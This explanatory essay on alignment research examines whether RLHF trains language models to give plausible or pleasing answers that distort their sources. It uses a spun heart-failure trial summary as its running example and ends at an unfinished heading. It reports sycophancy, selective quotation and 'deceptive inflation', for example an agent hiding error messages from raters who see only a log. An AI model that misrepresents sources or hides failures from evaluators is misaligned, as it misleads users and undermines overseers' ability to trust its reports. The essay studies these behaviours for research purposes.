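# Why RLHF-trained language models may favour plausible answers over faithfulness to their sources

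## What source faithfulness is and how preference training works

People often ask a language model to work from a text they supply, for example to summarise a contract, pull quotations from a court judgment, or answer a question from a few web pages. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches the documents and adds them to the model's input. In both cases the reader relies on the answer to match the text, often because they have no time to open it. An answer has source faithfulness when it contains only what the supplied text supports and does not distort that text.

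Developers also fine-tune most of these models on judgements from people, called raters, about which answers they prefer. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict human preferences, and the first is trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. A rater who doesn't read the source can judge only how convincing an answer sounds and how well it does what the user asked. For this reason, RLHF is suspected of teaching models to misrepresent sources, though researchers still dispute whether it does.

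Suppose a user uploads the report of a trial in 600 heart-failure patients, half on a drug and half on placebo. The main outcome was admission to hospital within a year: 24% on the drug, 26% on placebo, a gap well within chance. The trial's authors also looked at eight subgroups. In one of them, 200 patients with diabetes, the figures were 20% and 34%, which is statistically significant taken alone. The authors call that result exploratory, and with reason, since eight independent looks at a useless drug would turn up at least one "significant" difference about a third of the time. The user asks for a summary of "how this trial shows the drug works". Here is a faithful answer:

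> The trial does not show that the drug works. Over a year, 24% of patients on the drug and 26% on placebo went into hospital, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients with diabetes did better on the drug (20% against 34%), but this was one of eight subgroups and was reported as exploratory.

And here is another answer, just as fluent:

> The trial shows that the drug keeps high-risk patients out of hospital. Among patients with diabetes, 20% of those on the drug went into hospital within a year, against 34% on placebo, a statistically significant reduction. The findings support its use in this group.

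Every number in the second version comes from the report, but it is still a bent answer, meaning one that misstates the source in the direction the asker wants. It does what the user requested, and it is at least as plausible as the first version. Plausibility here means how convincing an answer seems to a reader who has not checked it against the source.

Human authors write this way too. Medical researchers call it spin, which *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* defines as reporting, deliberate or not, that presents a treatment as beneficial when the results were not positive. In one recognised type, a paper acknowledges that the main outcome was null but then emphasises a different result that was significant. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* reviewed 71 randomized trials in multiple myeloma and found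 spin in 25, including 12 that emphasised secondary outcomes and 6 that emphasised subgroups.

### What counts as faithful

A summary is faithful to its source if it matches what the source says, even when the source is wrong. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article stating that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the regulator rejected the vaccine is unfaithful to that article. If the article had been wrong, a faithful summary would have repeated the mistake. The difference between faithfulness and truth matters in practice because sources can contain spin. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025), which tests how 22 language models handle spin, cites an estimate that it appears in about 60% of abstracts of trials with a non-significant main outcome. A model that repeats the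 spin in such an abstract is faithful to it but misleads the reader about the treatment.

The two also diverge when a document contradicts what a model learned in training. Faithfulness then requires in-context updating, where the model changes its answer because of information in its input, even if the document is wrong.

Researchers have not always distinguished the two. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early RLHF-trained assistant. They measured what they called truthfulness partly by counting closed-domain hallucinations, meaning content absent from the input in tasks where the answer should come only from the input. Their RLHF models produced fewer of these than GPT-3, the model they started from. This count measures faithfulness, but only partially, because it would miss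 the bent summary of the heart-failure trial, which contains no invented facts or figures.

The line between faithful and unfaithful sentences is hard to draw. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) classifies summary sentences by what the source document implies. A sentence is supported if the document implies it, and contradicts the document if the document implies its negation. It is fabricated if the document implies neither and adding outside knowledge would not make it follow. An in-between class contains sentences that follow from the document only with the help of outside knowledge. The paper's example is a summary that credits a golfer with six Masters titles, which is correct, though the article mentions only six green jackets. In the paper's set of 2,044 summary sentences, about 9% on average fell into this class, while roughly 6% of sentences from GPT-5,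 a leading model of 2025, were hallucinations. A difference of a few percentage points between two published hallucination rates may therefore be due to how each team classified these in-between sentences.

Omission is a bigger problem for the trial example. Evaluators commonly check a summary one sentence at a time, and many now use an AI judge, a language model that grades answers in place of a human. *Averaging Bias* (2026) instructs one such judge to count a sentence as faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it, and to count doubtful cases as unfaithful. But under the annotation guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), a sentence can leave out details and still be consistent with its source, since every summary leaves things out. The middle sentence of the bent answer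 passes both tests, so a summary made of that sentence alone would get a perfect score.

| Way of failing the source | Example from the trial | Does a sentence-by-sentence check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | "Patients on the drug also slept better" (the report has nothing on sleep) | Yes |
| Contradiction | "Admissions fell significantly across the whole trial" | Yes |
| Overstatement | "The findings support its use in this group" | Depends on how strict the checker is |
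| Selective quotation | The diabetes result, without the main outcome | Usually not |
| Citation that does not support its claim | A correct sentence about admissions, with a reference to the page on side effects | Only if the checker opens the cited page |

A bent answer can use any of these, but those in the lower rows suit it best because they don't require the writer to say anything outright false. Studies that count only inventions and contradictions tend to miss bent answers.

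Researchers also use "faithful" to describe written reasoning that reflects the computation that produced a model's answer. Whether reasoning is faithful in this sense affects whether people can supervise a model by reading it, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses at length. This is separate from source faithfulness, because a model's reasoning could accurately show how it produced the distorted summary of the trial, or conceal how it produced a correct one.

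### How preference training works

Training starts with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict missing or upcoming words across an enormous body of text. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, call this self-supervised because the text supplies the right answers without anyone labelling it. The resulting model can continue almost any document but does not reliably do what a user asks.

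In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write examples of good answers and the model learns to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues, whose procedure became the template, used about 13,000 prompts for this stage, with demonstrations from a team of around 40 contractors.

Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and each ranking was split into pairs with a winner and a loser. Just under 9% of these prompts asked the model to summarise a text, answer questions from it or extract information from it; most of the rest asked for open-ended writing, brainstorming or general answers. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the winner need not be correct, only better than the alternatives. If every summary of the trial misrepresents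 it, one of them is still marked as the winner.

The developers next fit a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The usual recipe is the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding ten points to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged because they depend only on the gap. Fitting adjusts the reward model to assign high probability to the raters' choices, by minimising the average of −log P(winner preferred to loser) over all the pairs.

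If 60% of raters preferred the unfaithful summary to the faithful one, the best-fitting gap in reward would be log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 in the unfaithful summary's favour. The reward model's prompt includes the trial report, so the model could learn to check answers against sources. Whether it does depends on whether checking helps it predict the raters' choices. The label records only which summary a rater chose, not the reason.

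Reinforcement learning comes last. The model writes answers to fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this would push the model towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. The quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts x and answers y, is

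r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, π_SFT(y|x) is the probability under the SFT model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start costs 2.3β. A small β or a long run means more optimisation pressure, which is how hard the process pushes towards high scores. Developers can also apply such pressure without any further training, by drawing N answers and keeping the one the reward model scores highest; this is best-of-N.

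The raters' criteria matter at least as much as the mathematics. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to consider truthfulness. When criteria conflicted, they prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. If the source does not support a request's premise, raters could easily prefer different answers under these two sets of priorities.

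### Other methods, and what developers report using

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs and Bradley-Terry formula but adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the winning answer relative to the losing one, measuring both against the starting model's probabilities. If raters favour answers that distort their sources, DPO trains the model to favour them too. In AI feedback, a language model compares the answers instead of a person. An AI judge can read a forty-page report in seconds, so limited time is no longer a reason not to check the source, but the judge may have learned human preferences from human data.

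Rewards for checkable answers differ more from preference training because they do not depend on anyone's opinion. A program can test whether a sum is right or whether code runs. It cannot check a summary of a trial in the same way, so training on mathematics does not obviously make a model more faithful to its sources.

Developers report using most of these together. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes SFT followed by reinforcement learning on many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists human preference data alongside reinforcement learning on reasoning and theorem-proving data. Human preference data also appears in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and in a July 2026 summary of Gemini's training data (Google, 2026). In February 2026, Anthropic named both RLHF and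 reinforcement learning from AI feedback for Claude Opus 4.6. In July 2026, it described training Claude Opus 5 towards the values in a written constitution, with crowd workers still doing what it calls preference selection.

OpenAI has become less specific about how it trains its models. The account of training in the GPT-6 Astra card covers reinforcement learning for reasoning and does not mention preference data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company may train on ChatGPT conversations and has vendors create data, but not whether any of this data consists of preference labels. Smaller teams can do without new raters. The RLHF stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), a language model with a published training recipe, used a downloaded reward model. Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI preference data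 in the latest models. "RLHF-trained" is therefore a fair but loose description of most current assistants, and results from a pure 2022-style pipeline may not apply to them.

### The claim in two parts

The suspicion about RLHF runs together two claims that need different evidence.

The first explanation is that training rewards what sounds right. This would happen if raters checked the source badly or not at all, and so preferred a confident, well-organised error to a clumsier accurate answer. OpenAI researchers gave a similar early warning that models might choose sources for how convincing they are. The problem does not depend on what the user wants, so a neutral request to "summarise this trial" would be enough to produce it, and the errors could favour any conclusion.

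The second claim is that training rewards what the asker hopes to hear. This is a form of sycophancy, agreement with a user's stated or implied view against the evidence. Checking the source may not prevent it, because a rater may know that the trial failed and still mark down an answer that refuses the request as worded. It also matters who does the rating. InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged answers to other people's prompts and had no stake in the drug, although their instructions did ask them to infer what the user intended. With a thumbs-up button, the askers themselves do the rating. OpenAI added a reward signal based on such feedback to a GPT-4o update in April 2025, withdrew the update within days because the model had become markedly sycophantic, and wrote afterwards that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This is decent evidence for the second claim in general conversation,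 but weaker evidence for documents, which the episode did not involve. OpenAI also said its main reward signal had held sycophancy in check until then, so reward training seems able to either increase or limit sycophancy.

Changing the request distinguishes the two claims. If the user asks how the trial shows that the drug *fails*, the second claim predicts a summary slanted against the drug, perhaps one that omits the diabetes result or treats a null finding as proof of no effect. The first claim predicts no such change.

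Both claims are about what training does, so a finished model's distortion of a source is not enough to establish either. The pretraining data may have included thousands of abstracts that spin their findings, or the model may have learned in SFT to answer a request for an argument with an argument. Attributing the distortion to preference training requires evidence that the distortion grows when that training is added, or that the rewards favour it.

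## Theory: what a rater rewards when the source goes unchecked

Suppose raters choose between two summaries of a trial without opening the trial report. The argument that their choices will favour a bent answer has four premises:

1. Checking an answer against a long source takes far longer than reading the answer.
2. Raters have limited time, so they leave many answers unchecked.
3. A misstatement that nobody checks costs the answer nothing.
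4. Raters who have not checked tend to prefer the answer that gives the asker what they wanted.

If all four hold, the preference data will reward answers that distort the source, at least where the source is long and the asker hopes for a particular conclusion. Separate theorems address how much training then amplifies a modest advantage for such answers.

Three of the premises are empirical. Checking an answer against its source almost certainly takes a lot of effort for a forty-page report, but it takes seconds for a one-paragraph email. How often raters check depends on their pay, their instructions and how the rating software displays the source. Theorists mostly assume an answer to this question. For example, *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), which concerns AI agents, starts from the observation that human evaluators may lack the time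 and capacity to assess everything an agent did. Experiments are needed to find out what raters prefer when they don't check, and the results could favour either kind of answer, since some people may find an answer that admits a null result more credible than one that doesn't.

Almost by definition, a misstatement doesn't lower an answer's rating if the rater never checks the source. The exception is a misstatement that contradicts the rest of the answer or something the rater already knows. The distorted summary of the heart-failure trial does neither. Its figures are consistent with one another, and a rater would need the trial report to find out that the main outcome is missing.

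### Making answers easier to check

Developers saw the problem early and tried to make checking easier. *WebGPT*, by Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, describes a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained in 2021 to search the web, copy passages from the pages it opened, and cite them in its answers. With these citations, raters did not need to do their own research and only had to judge whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim.

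These raters were more careful than those assumed in the argument. Most had a degree, they spent about ten minutes on each comparison, and their instructions put unsupported information first among the things to weigh. But for most of the project, they had to follow the full claim-by-claim procedure in only 10% of comparisons. In the rest, they could skip everything except the final verdict, and only that verdict went into training. The researchers also found that raters struggled to spot subtle hallucinations.

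Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure gave models an incentive to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", whether or not they reflected the evidence fairly. OpenAI predicted in its announcement of the project that a sufficiently capable model would do this, and reported that there were already signs of it. The paper describes one such sign: WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions built into a question.

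The evidence for this is thin. The researchers took 20 conspiracy theories and common misconceptions and wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each. One affirming question asked why the government faked the moon landing. Affirming questions seemed to draw inaccurate answers more often, though the researchers thought the sample was too small to be sure. They found no clear sign that the wording changed whether the model endorsed or rejected the belief, and models of all three sizes rejected it more often than they endorsed it. The experiment also didn't include a model without preference training for comparison, so the habit of accepting a question's assumptions could have come from GPT-3 itself. Accepting an assumption is also different from choosing references to please a rater.

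*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes DeepMind's GopherCite, which backed each answer with one quotation from a web page or a document the user supplied. Software forced the quotation to be verbatim, so the model could not invent it. Raters marked an answer "plausible" if it was a reasonable, on-topic reply, even if it did not convince them. They marked it "supported" if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They then chose the answer they preferred.

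Training on these preferences made answers better supported. On explanatory questions taken from Reddit, 36% of the SFT model's first answers were both plausible and supported. The figure rose to 46% after reinforcement learning, and to 67% when the reward model also picked the best of 16 answers. With 121 questions, the gain from 36% to 46% could be noise, but the gain to 67% is too large to be noise. So preference training can make answers more faithful to the evidence when raters can see that evidence.

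However, the raters saw the quotation but not the page it came from. Menick and colleagues gave the reward model the same view because they wanted it to judge based on what a user would see. They acknowledged the gaps this left. A model could quote a study that seems convincing only to someone unaware that others had failed to replicate it. It could present one side of a dispute as settled, or quote a source that is wrong. Some true claims, especially negative ones, have no short passage that supports them.

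GopherCite's results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to invite misconceptions, show that an answer can be supported by a source without being true. Raters found 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The researchers pointed out that the model could not have found a quote to support a true answer, since nobody publishes pages denying that Red Bull makes people grow wings. The answer was also partly unfaithful to its source, because the page presented the phrase as advertising.

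### How much checking is enough

Return to the two summaries of the heart-failure trial, and suppose that raters who don't check prefer the bent one 70% of the time, while raters who check prefer it 5% of the time. These inputs are illustrative, not measurements. If raters check a share c of the comparisons, the bent answer wins

0.70 × (1 − c) + 0.05 × c = 0.70 − 0.65c

of them. It loses its majority when c exceeds 0.20/0.65, or about 31%. The reward model fits this pooled result, and the last column below gives the gap in reward that the Bradley-Terry formula would assign.

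| Share of comparisons checked | Bent answer wins | Reward gap in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 12% | 62% | 0.50 |
| 31% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 37.5% | −0.51 |

The threshold depends heavily on the inputs. If raters who don't check the source prefer the bent answer only 55% of the time, checking 10% of comparisons is enough to remove its advantage. If they prefer it 90% of the time, removing the advantage requires checking 47%. If half the checks miss the omission, the threshold rises from the original 31% to 62%.

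The preference among raters who check the source matters most. If some of them knowingly reward agreement, and this raises their overall preference for the bent answer from 5% to 30%, raters must check half of all comparisons to remove that answer's majority. If the preference is 50% or higher, no amount of checking removes the majority.

An average checking rate can also hide the problem. Suppose half the sources are a page long and half are long reports, and raters check 60% of answers about the short sources but only 5% of answers about the long ones. The overall rate is 32.5%, just above the threshold, yet the bent answer still wins about 67% of comparisons on the long reports. A reward model given the source could learn to favour faithful answers about short documents and pleasing answers about long ones.

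### A formal version

The calculation takes the raters' preferences as given. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) derives them from what a rater sees and believes. In its model, a course of events s has a true value G(s), but the rater sees only part of s. The rater therefore estimates the value by averaging over the courses of events that could lie behind the visible part, weighted by how likely each seems. The rater's choice between two options then follows a formula like Bradley-Terry, applied to these estimates, written G_obs(s).

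If the same events always look the same to the rater, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons will learn G_obs instead of G, up to an added constant. Training then maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs over the model's behaviour, but the developer wanted to maximise J, the average of G.

Lang and colleagues define two errors. Overestimation is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and underestimation is the amount by which it falls short; each is zero when the error runs the other way. They then define two ways in which a model can go wrong, relative to some reference model:

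- **Deceptive inflation:** average overestimation is higher, and so is J_obs. The model scores better while raters overrate it more.
- **Overjustification:** average underestimation is lower, but so is J. The model removes raters' doubts at the expense of doing the job well.

Their central theorem compares a model that maximises J_obs but not J with one that maximises J but not J_obs. Relative to the second model, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows because, for any model, J_obs minus J equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. The first model has the higher J_obs and the lower J, so this difference is larger for it, and it must have higher overestimation, lower underestimation or both. Higher overestimation together with higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation together with lower J is overjustification.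 Lang and colleagues show that the same problem arises with DPO.

In their examples, a model installs software and the rater reads only a log. In the first, the model can suppress error messages. If the log shows nothing for a step, the model may have skipped the step or hidden a failure, and a rater who thinks hidden failures are rare will end up rewarding the model for hiding them. In the second, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log by default. A rater who suspects that a step missing from the log was skipped will reward long, tedious logs, even though they would rather not read them.

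A rater who hasn't read the trial report is in much the same position. Suppose the rater gets 10 points from a convincing, accurate summary showing that the drug works, 0 from a misleading one, and 6 from a plain statement that the trial failed. A rater who thinks the convincing summary has an 80% chance of being accurate will value it at 8 and prefer it. Because the trial failed, the summary is actually worth 0, so the rater overestimates it by 8 points. A rater who puts the chance at 50% will value it at 5 and prefer the plain statement. But a suspicious rater may also mark down honest answers that don't include proof, and so teach the model overjustification, in which it buries a good summary under quotations and page references.

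Lang and colleagues deliberately leave out models whose output describes events to the rater, as a summary does. Their mathematics still applies if the text of the answer counts as part of the events, since they allow the rater's beliefs to take any form. The theorem has more important limits. It describes fully optimised models and doesn't quantify how much distortion real training would cause. It also assumes that raters calculate expected values, which Lang and colleagues call unrealistic. Their experiments used simulated raters in tiny environments, with no language model. Finally, the theorem gives no reason to expect unfaithful answers if the faithful answer is the one that best pleases a rater who doesn't check the source. That may well be the usual case for neutral requests, where nobody is hoping for a particular conclusion and the easiest way to write a convincing summary is to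 follow the text.

Supplying RLHF with the rater's beliefs can sometimes correct for what the rater didn't see. In four simulated settings, standard RLHF never found the best behaviour, while the version given those beliefs found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed where two outcomes looked identical to the rater, because the rater's choices could then show only a blend of the two outcomes' values. If raters never open the source, an accurate summary and a misleading one with the same wording also look identical, so collecting more of their choices would not show how much they mind being misled.

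*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests training the reward model only on what raters saw, so that it doesn't attribute their choices to material they never read. In theory, the reward model could then generalise to cases where it is given all the material, but it would still need some way to learn that a mismatch with the source is bad.

### When checks, experts and quotations work

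Spot checks are weak in ordinary preference training because an answer caught in a misstatement loses only one comparison, as it would for dull prose. A developer can strengthen the checks by giving checked comparisons more weight. With the illustrative inputs above and 12% checking, counting each checked comparison about 3.3 times would remove the bent answer's advantage. Lang and colleagues likewise suggest mixing expensive evaluations based on full information with cheap partial ones. The checks need to cover long documents as well as those that are easy to check, or the reward model may learn where checks are rare.

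Expert raters can read a source faster, and they may notice that an answer leaves something out without opening the source. A statistician, for example, would wonder why a summary reports one subgroup and no main outcome. Expertise matters even when the rater reads everything. *RLHS* (2025) argues that RLHF goes wrong wherever people are significantly uncertain about what they are seeing or what will follow from it. A rater who reads the trial report but doesn't know why eight subgroups are a problem could still prefer the misleading answer. But even an experienced lawyer has to read a contract to know what it contains. Menick and colleagues screened their raters by requiring 85% agreement with the researchers' own preferences, but two people looking at the same quotation can agree completely and both miss what it leaves out.

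Required quotations work best for questions about individual claims. If the user asks what share of patients on the drug went into hospital, one line of the report answers the question, and a rater can check that line in seconds. As long as raters read the quotation, the argument that they reward plausible answers over faithful ones largely fails for invented or contradicted facts.

Whether the trial shows that the drug works depends on the whole report, so a model that quotes accurately can still mislead by choosing what to quote. It can quote the diabetes result word for word, and a rater will correctly find that the quotation supports the sentence beside it. The quotation might even help the distorted answer, since Nakano and colleagues observed that citations made WebGPT's answers look more authoritative.

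The WebGPT and GopherCite teams both hoped debate would help, with a second model looking for evidence against the first one's answer. For the heart-failure trial, the second model would only need to quote the line giving 24% and 26% for the main outcome, and the rater could see the problem without reading the report. This would make omissions much easier to catch, but only if the second model finds the right passage and doesn't quote selectively itself.

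## Theory: how training enlarges a small preference for pleasing answers

In the illustrative figures used so far, raters who check 12% of comparisons choose the bent summary of the trial 62% of the time. A model trained hard on this mild preference could give bent summaries far more often than that. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this amplification happens. They study agreement with a user's false belief, tracing it from raters' choices to the reward and from the reward to the model's behaviour. The link from reward to behaviour is simpler, so it comes first.

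### How the reward reweights a model's answers

Shapira and colleagues analyse the InstructGPT objective, in which β sets the strength of the drift penalty. The results are easier to read in terms of its reciprocal, k = 1/β, which measures optimisation pressure. (The paper uses the letter β for this k.) For each prompt x, training looks for the probabilities π(y|x) that maximise

average of r(x, y) − (1/k) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

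where π₀ is the starting model (usually the SFT model) and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) over the answers of the model in training. This problem has an exact solution:

π_k(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(k·r(x, y)) / Z

Z is the average of e^(k·r) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this idealised picture, training multiplies the probability of each answer the starting model could already give by a weight that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, and it creates no new answers. If one answer scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of 2.7 at pressure 1 and by a factor of 55 at pressure 4.

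Now let g(x, y) be any bounded measure of behaviour, such as whether an answer contains an apology. The paper's first theorem gives the change in its average:

average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, e^(k·r)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the starting model's answers. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when it tends to occur in answers with large weights. The result follows because the average of g after training is the starting model's average of g · e^(k·r) divided by Z, and subtracting the old average of g leaves the covariance divided by Z.

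Shapira and colleagues apply the theorem to answers that endorse a false belief, and they don't discuss summaries or documents. But the theorem holds for any bounded g, so it also applies when g is 1 for an answer that misstates the source in the asker's favour and 0 otherwise. None of the paper's experiments test this case directly.

### What a 62% preference turns into

For a yes-or-no behaviour, the result is easiest to state in odds. Let m₁ be the average of e^(k·r) over the starting model's bent answers and m₀ the average over its faithful ones. Then

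odds of a bent answer after training = odds before × m₁/m₀

Suppose every bent summary scores higher than every faithful one by the same amount, log(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. The ratio m₁/m₀ is then 1.63^k, so each extra unit of pressure multiplies the odds of a bent summary by 1.63.

| Bent share before training | Pressure 1 | Pressure 2 | Pressure 4 | Pressure 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 2.6% | 6.7% | 34% |
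| 20% | 29% | 40% | 64% | 93% |
| 50% | 62% | 73% | 88% | 98% |

A model that starts at 50% reproduces the raters' preference at pressure 1 and becomes more one-sided than the raters at higher pressures.

The top row rises slowly because the change in percentage points is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the bent share before training. This product is 0.16 when p is 20% and only 0.01 when p is 1%. Shapira and colleagues point out that if the starting model is confident in its answer whatever the user believes, the product is close to zero and amplification nearly disappears. Enough pressure still overcomes this protection. Even the rise from 1% to 2.6% is proportionally larger than one from 20% to 40%, which matters to a service that summarises millions of documents.

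A starting model probably gives few slanted answers to a plain request such as "summarise this trial". It may give many more when the user asks how the trial shows that the drug works, because its earlier training included plenty of text arguing for a predetermined conclusion. If so, preference training would cause most of its harm on leading requests.

### Average scores, top scores and best-of-N

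Real rewards vary among bent answers and among faithful ones. Under weak pressure e^(k·r) is roughly 1 + k·r, and the change in the bent share is roughly

k · p(1 − p) · (mean reward of bent answers − mean reward of faithful answers)

The direction therefore depends only on which kind of answer scores higher on average. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap.

Under strong pressure the highest-scoring answers dominate, which can reverse the effect of weak pressure. The paper proves this with an example that is easy to adapt to the trial. Suppose every bent summary scores 1, most faithful summaries are dull and score 0, and one faithful summary in twenty is so clear that it scores 3. Faithful summaries average only 0.15, so weak pressure favours bent ones, whose share rises from 20% to 26% at pressure 1. By pressure 2 their share has fallen to 8%, because the few very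 clear faithful summaries have become much more common. A few unusually persuasive bent answers can also spread in this way, even when the reward favours faithfulness on average.

Best-of-N behaves in a similar way. Let U be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Choosing the best of N answers changes the average of g by

N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

With N = 16, the weight U^15 is 0.86 for an answer at the 99th percentile and 0.00003 for one at the median. Only the ranking matters, so even a tiny reward gap can have a large effect if it is consistent. If every bent summary scored slightly higher than every faithful one, best-of-16 would return a bent summary whenever the sixteen draws included one. That would happen 97% of the time if 20% of the model's summaries were bent before selection, and 15% of the time if 1% were. In practice the scores of bent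 and faithful answers overlap, which makes the effect smaller.

### From raters' choices to the reward

Optimisation spreads a bias that the reward already contains. In preference training, that bias has to come from the comparisons, and Shapira and colleagues show that the important comparisons are what they call mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. They summarise raters' choices on these pairs in a single statistic:

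B(x) = average over mixed pairs of log( P / (1 − P) )

where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, B equals the mean reward gap, since the log-odds for each pair are then just the difference between two rewards. Bent summaries that beat every faithful summary 62% of the time would have a B of 0.49.

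B can be negative even when bent summaries win most mixed pairs. Suppose nine in ten bent summaries beat any faithful summary 60% of the time. The tenth contains a blunder that raters can spot without opening the report, such as a claim that the drug cures heart failure, and loses 99% of the time. Bent summaries still win 54% of mixed pairs, but B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, because a near-certain loss counts for much more in log-odds than a narrow win.

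With the same rewards, the exact solution puts the bent share below its starting level of 20% only at pressures under about 0.1. At higher pressures, training makes the blunders rarer but the bent summaries that narrowly win more common, and the overall share rises to 34% at pressure 2. A developer who looked only at the average reward gap would expect the share to fall.

Raters' choices may also fail to fit the Bradley-Terry formula. For example, they might prefer A to B and B to C, yet prefer C to A. Shapira and colleagues prove a weaker result for such cases: the mean reward gap is at least

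B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting how often the agreeing answer wins a mixed pair, and all the true and predicted win rates lie between δ and 1 − δ. If B is 0.49 and δ is 0.1, the bound guarantees a positive gap only when the average error is below 4.4 percentage points, which is a demanding standard. The gap can be negative even when B is positive. In a set of four answers constructed in the paper, B is 0.32 but the fitted reward gap is −0.07.

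### When users rate answers to their own prompts

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons B might be positive. Raters may like an answer that supports the user even when they don't share the user's belief. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found in existing preference data that people are more likely to prefer a response that matches the user's views. Raters may also share the user's misconception and choose the answer that matches it.

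If shared misconceptions matter much, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that RLHF on such ratings produces more sycophantic models than RLHF with independent raters, but they did not test this. The GPT-4o update that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward is consistent with this conjecture but does not confirm it, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI thought each change might have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined.

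The conjecture may or may not hold for documents. Someone who uploads a report because they have no time to read it would struggle to notice a misstatement and may well hope for a particular conclusion, whereas someone asking about a contract they drafted would notice a misstatement at once.

### Do real reward models favour agreement?

To find out, Shapira and colleagues used questions with a user's doubt or suggestion attached. The questions came mostly from two sets of short factual questions, TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted being unsure. In others the user replied to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

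For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user's position and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons and ranging from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user scored higher on average. This share was similar across the three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

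So reward models often favour a wrong answer that the user suggested, but the correcting answers still scored higher on 60 to 70% of prompts. An indifferent reward model would favour agreement about half the time, so these three lean towards correction overall. Whether training raises or lowers sycophancy across a whole set of prompts depends on the size of the score gaps as well as the number of prompts on each side, and these percentages don't measure the gaps.

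The instruction to support the user may also have made answers sound warmer or more assertive. The researchers didn't control for length or sentiment, so some of the measured gap could be a preference for style. Some of the questions are also odd tests of accuracy, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

The second experiment tested whether the reward gap predicts the direction of change. The researchers separated the prompts on which a reward model scored agreement higher from those on which it scored correction higher. For each prompt, they then drew N fresh answers from a different model, without the special instructions, and kept the one that the same reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-N. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the first group of prompts and fell on the second. This was expected, since selecting for a score should produce more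 of what scores well, but it was not guaranteed, because the gap came from another model's answers and best-of-N depends on the top scores, not the average. The researchers also found that a public RLHF-trained model was more sycophantic than the SFT model it started from.

These prompts are all short questions without a document, and for most of them a model or reward model can recognise the wrong answer from what it learned in pretraining. A reward model scoring summaries of the heart-failure trial would instead have to find the main outcome in the report and notice that the summary left it out. This difficulty could make a preference for the pleasing answer more common than 30 to 40%, but the experiments don't test that.

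### A penalty for agreement

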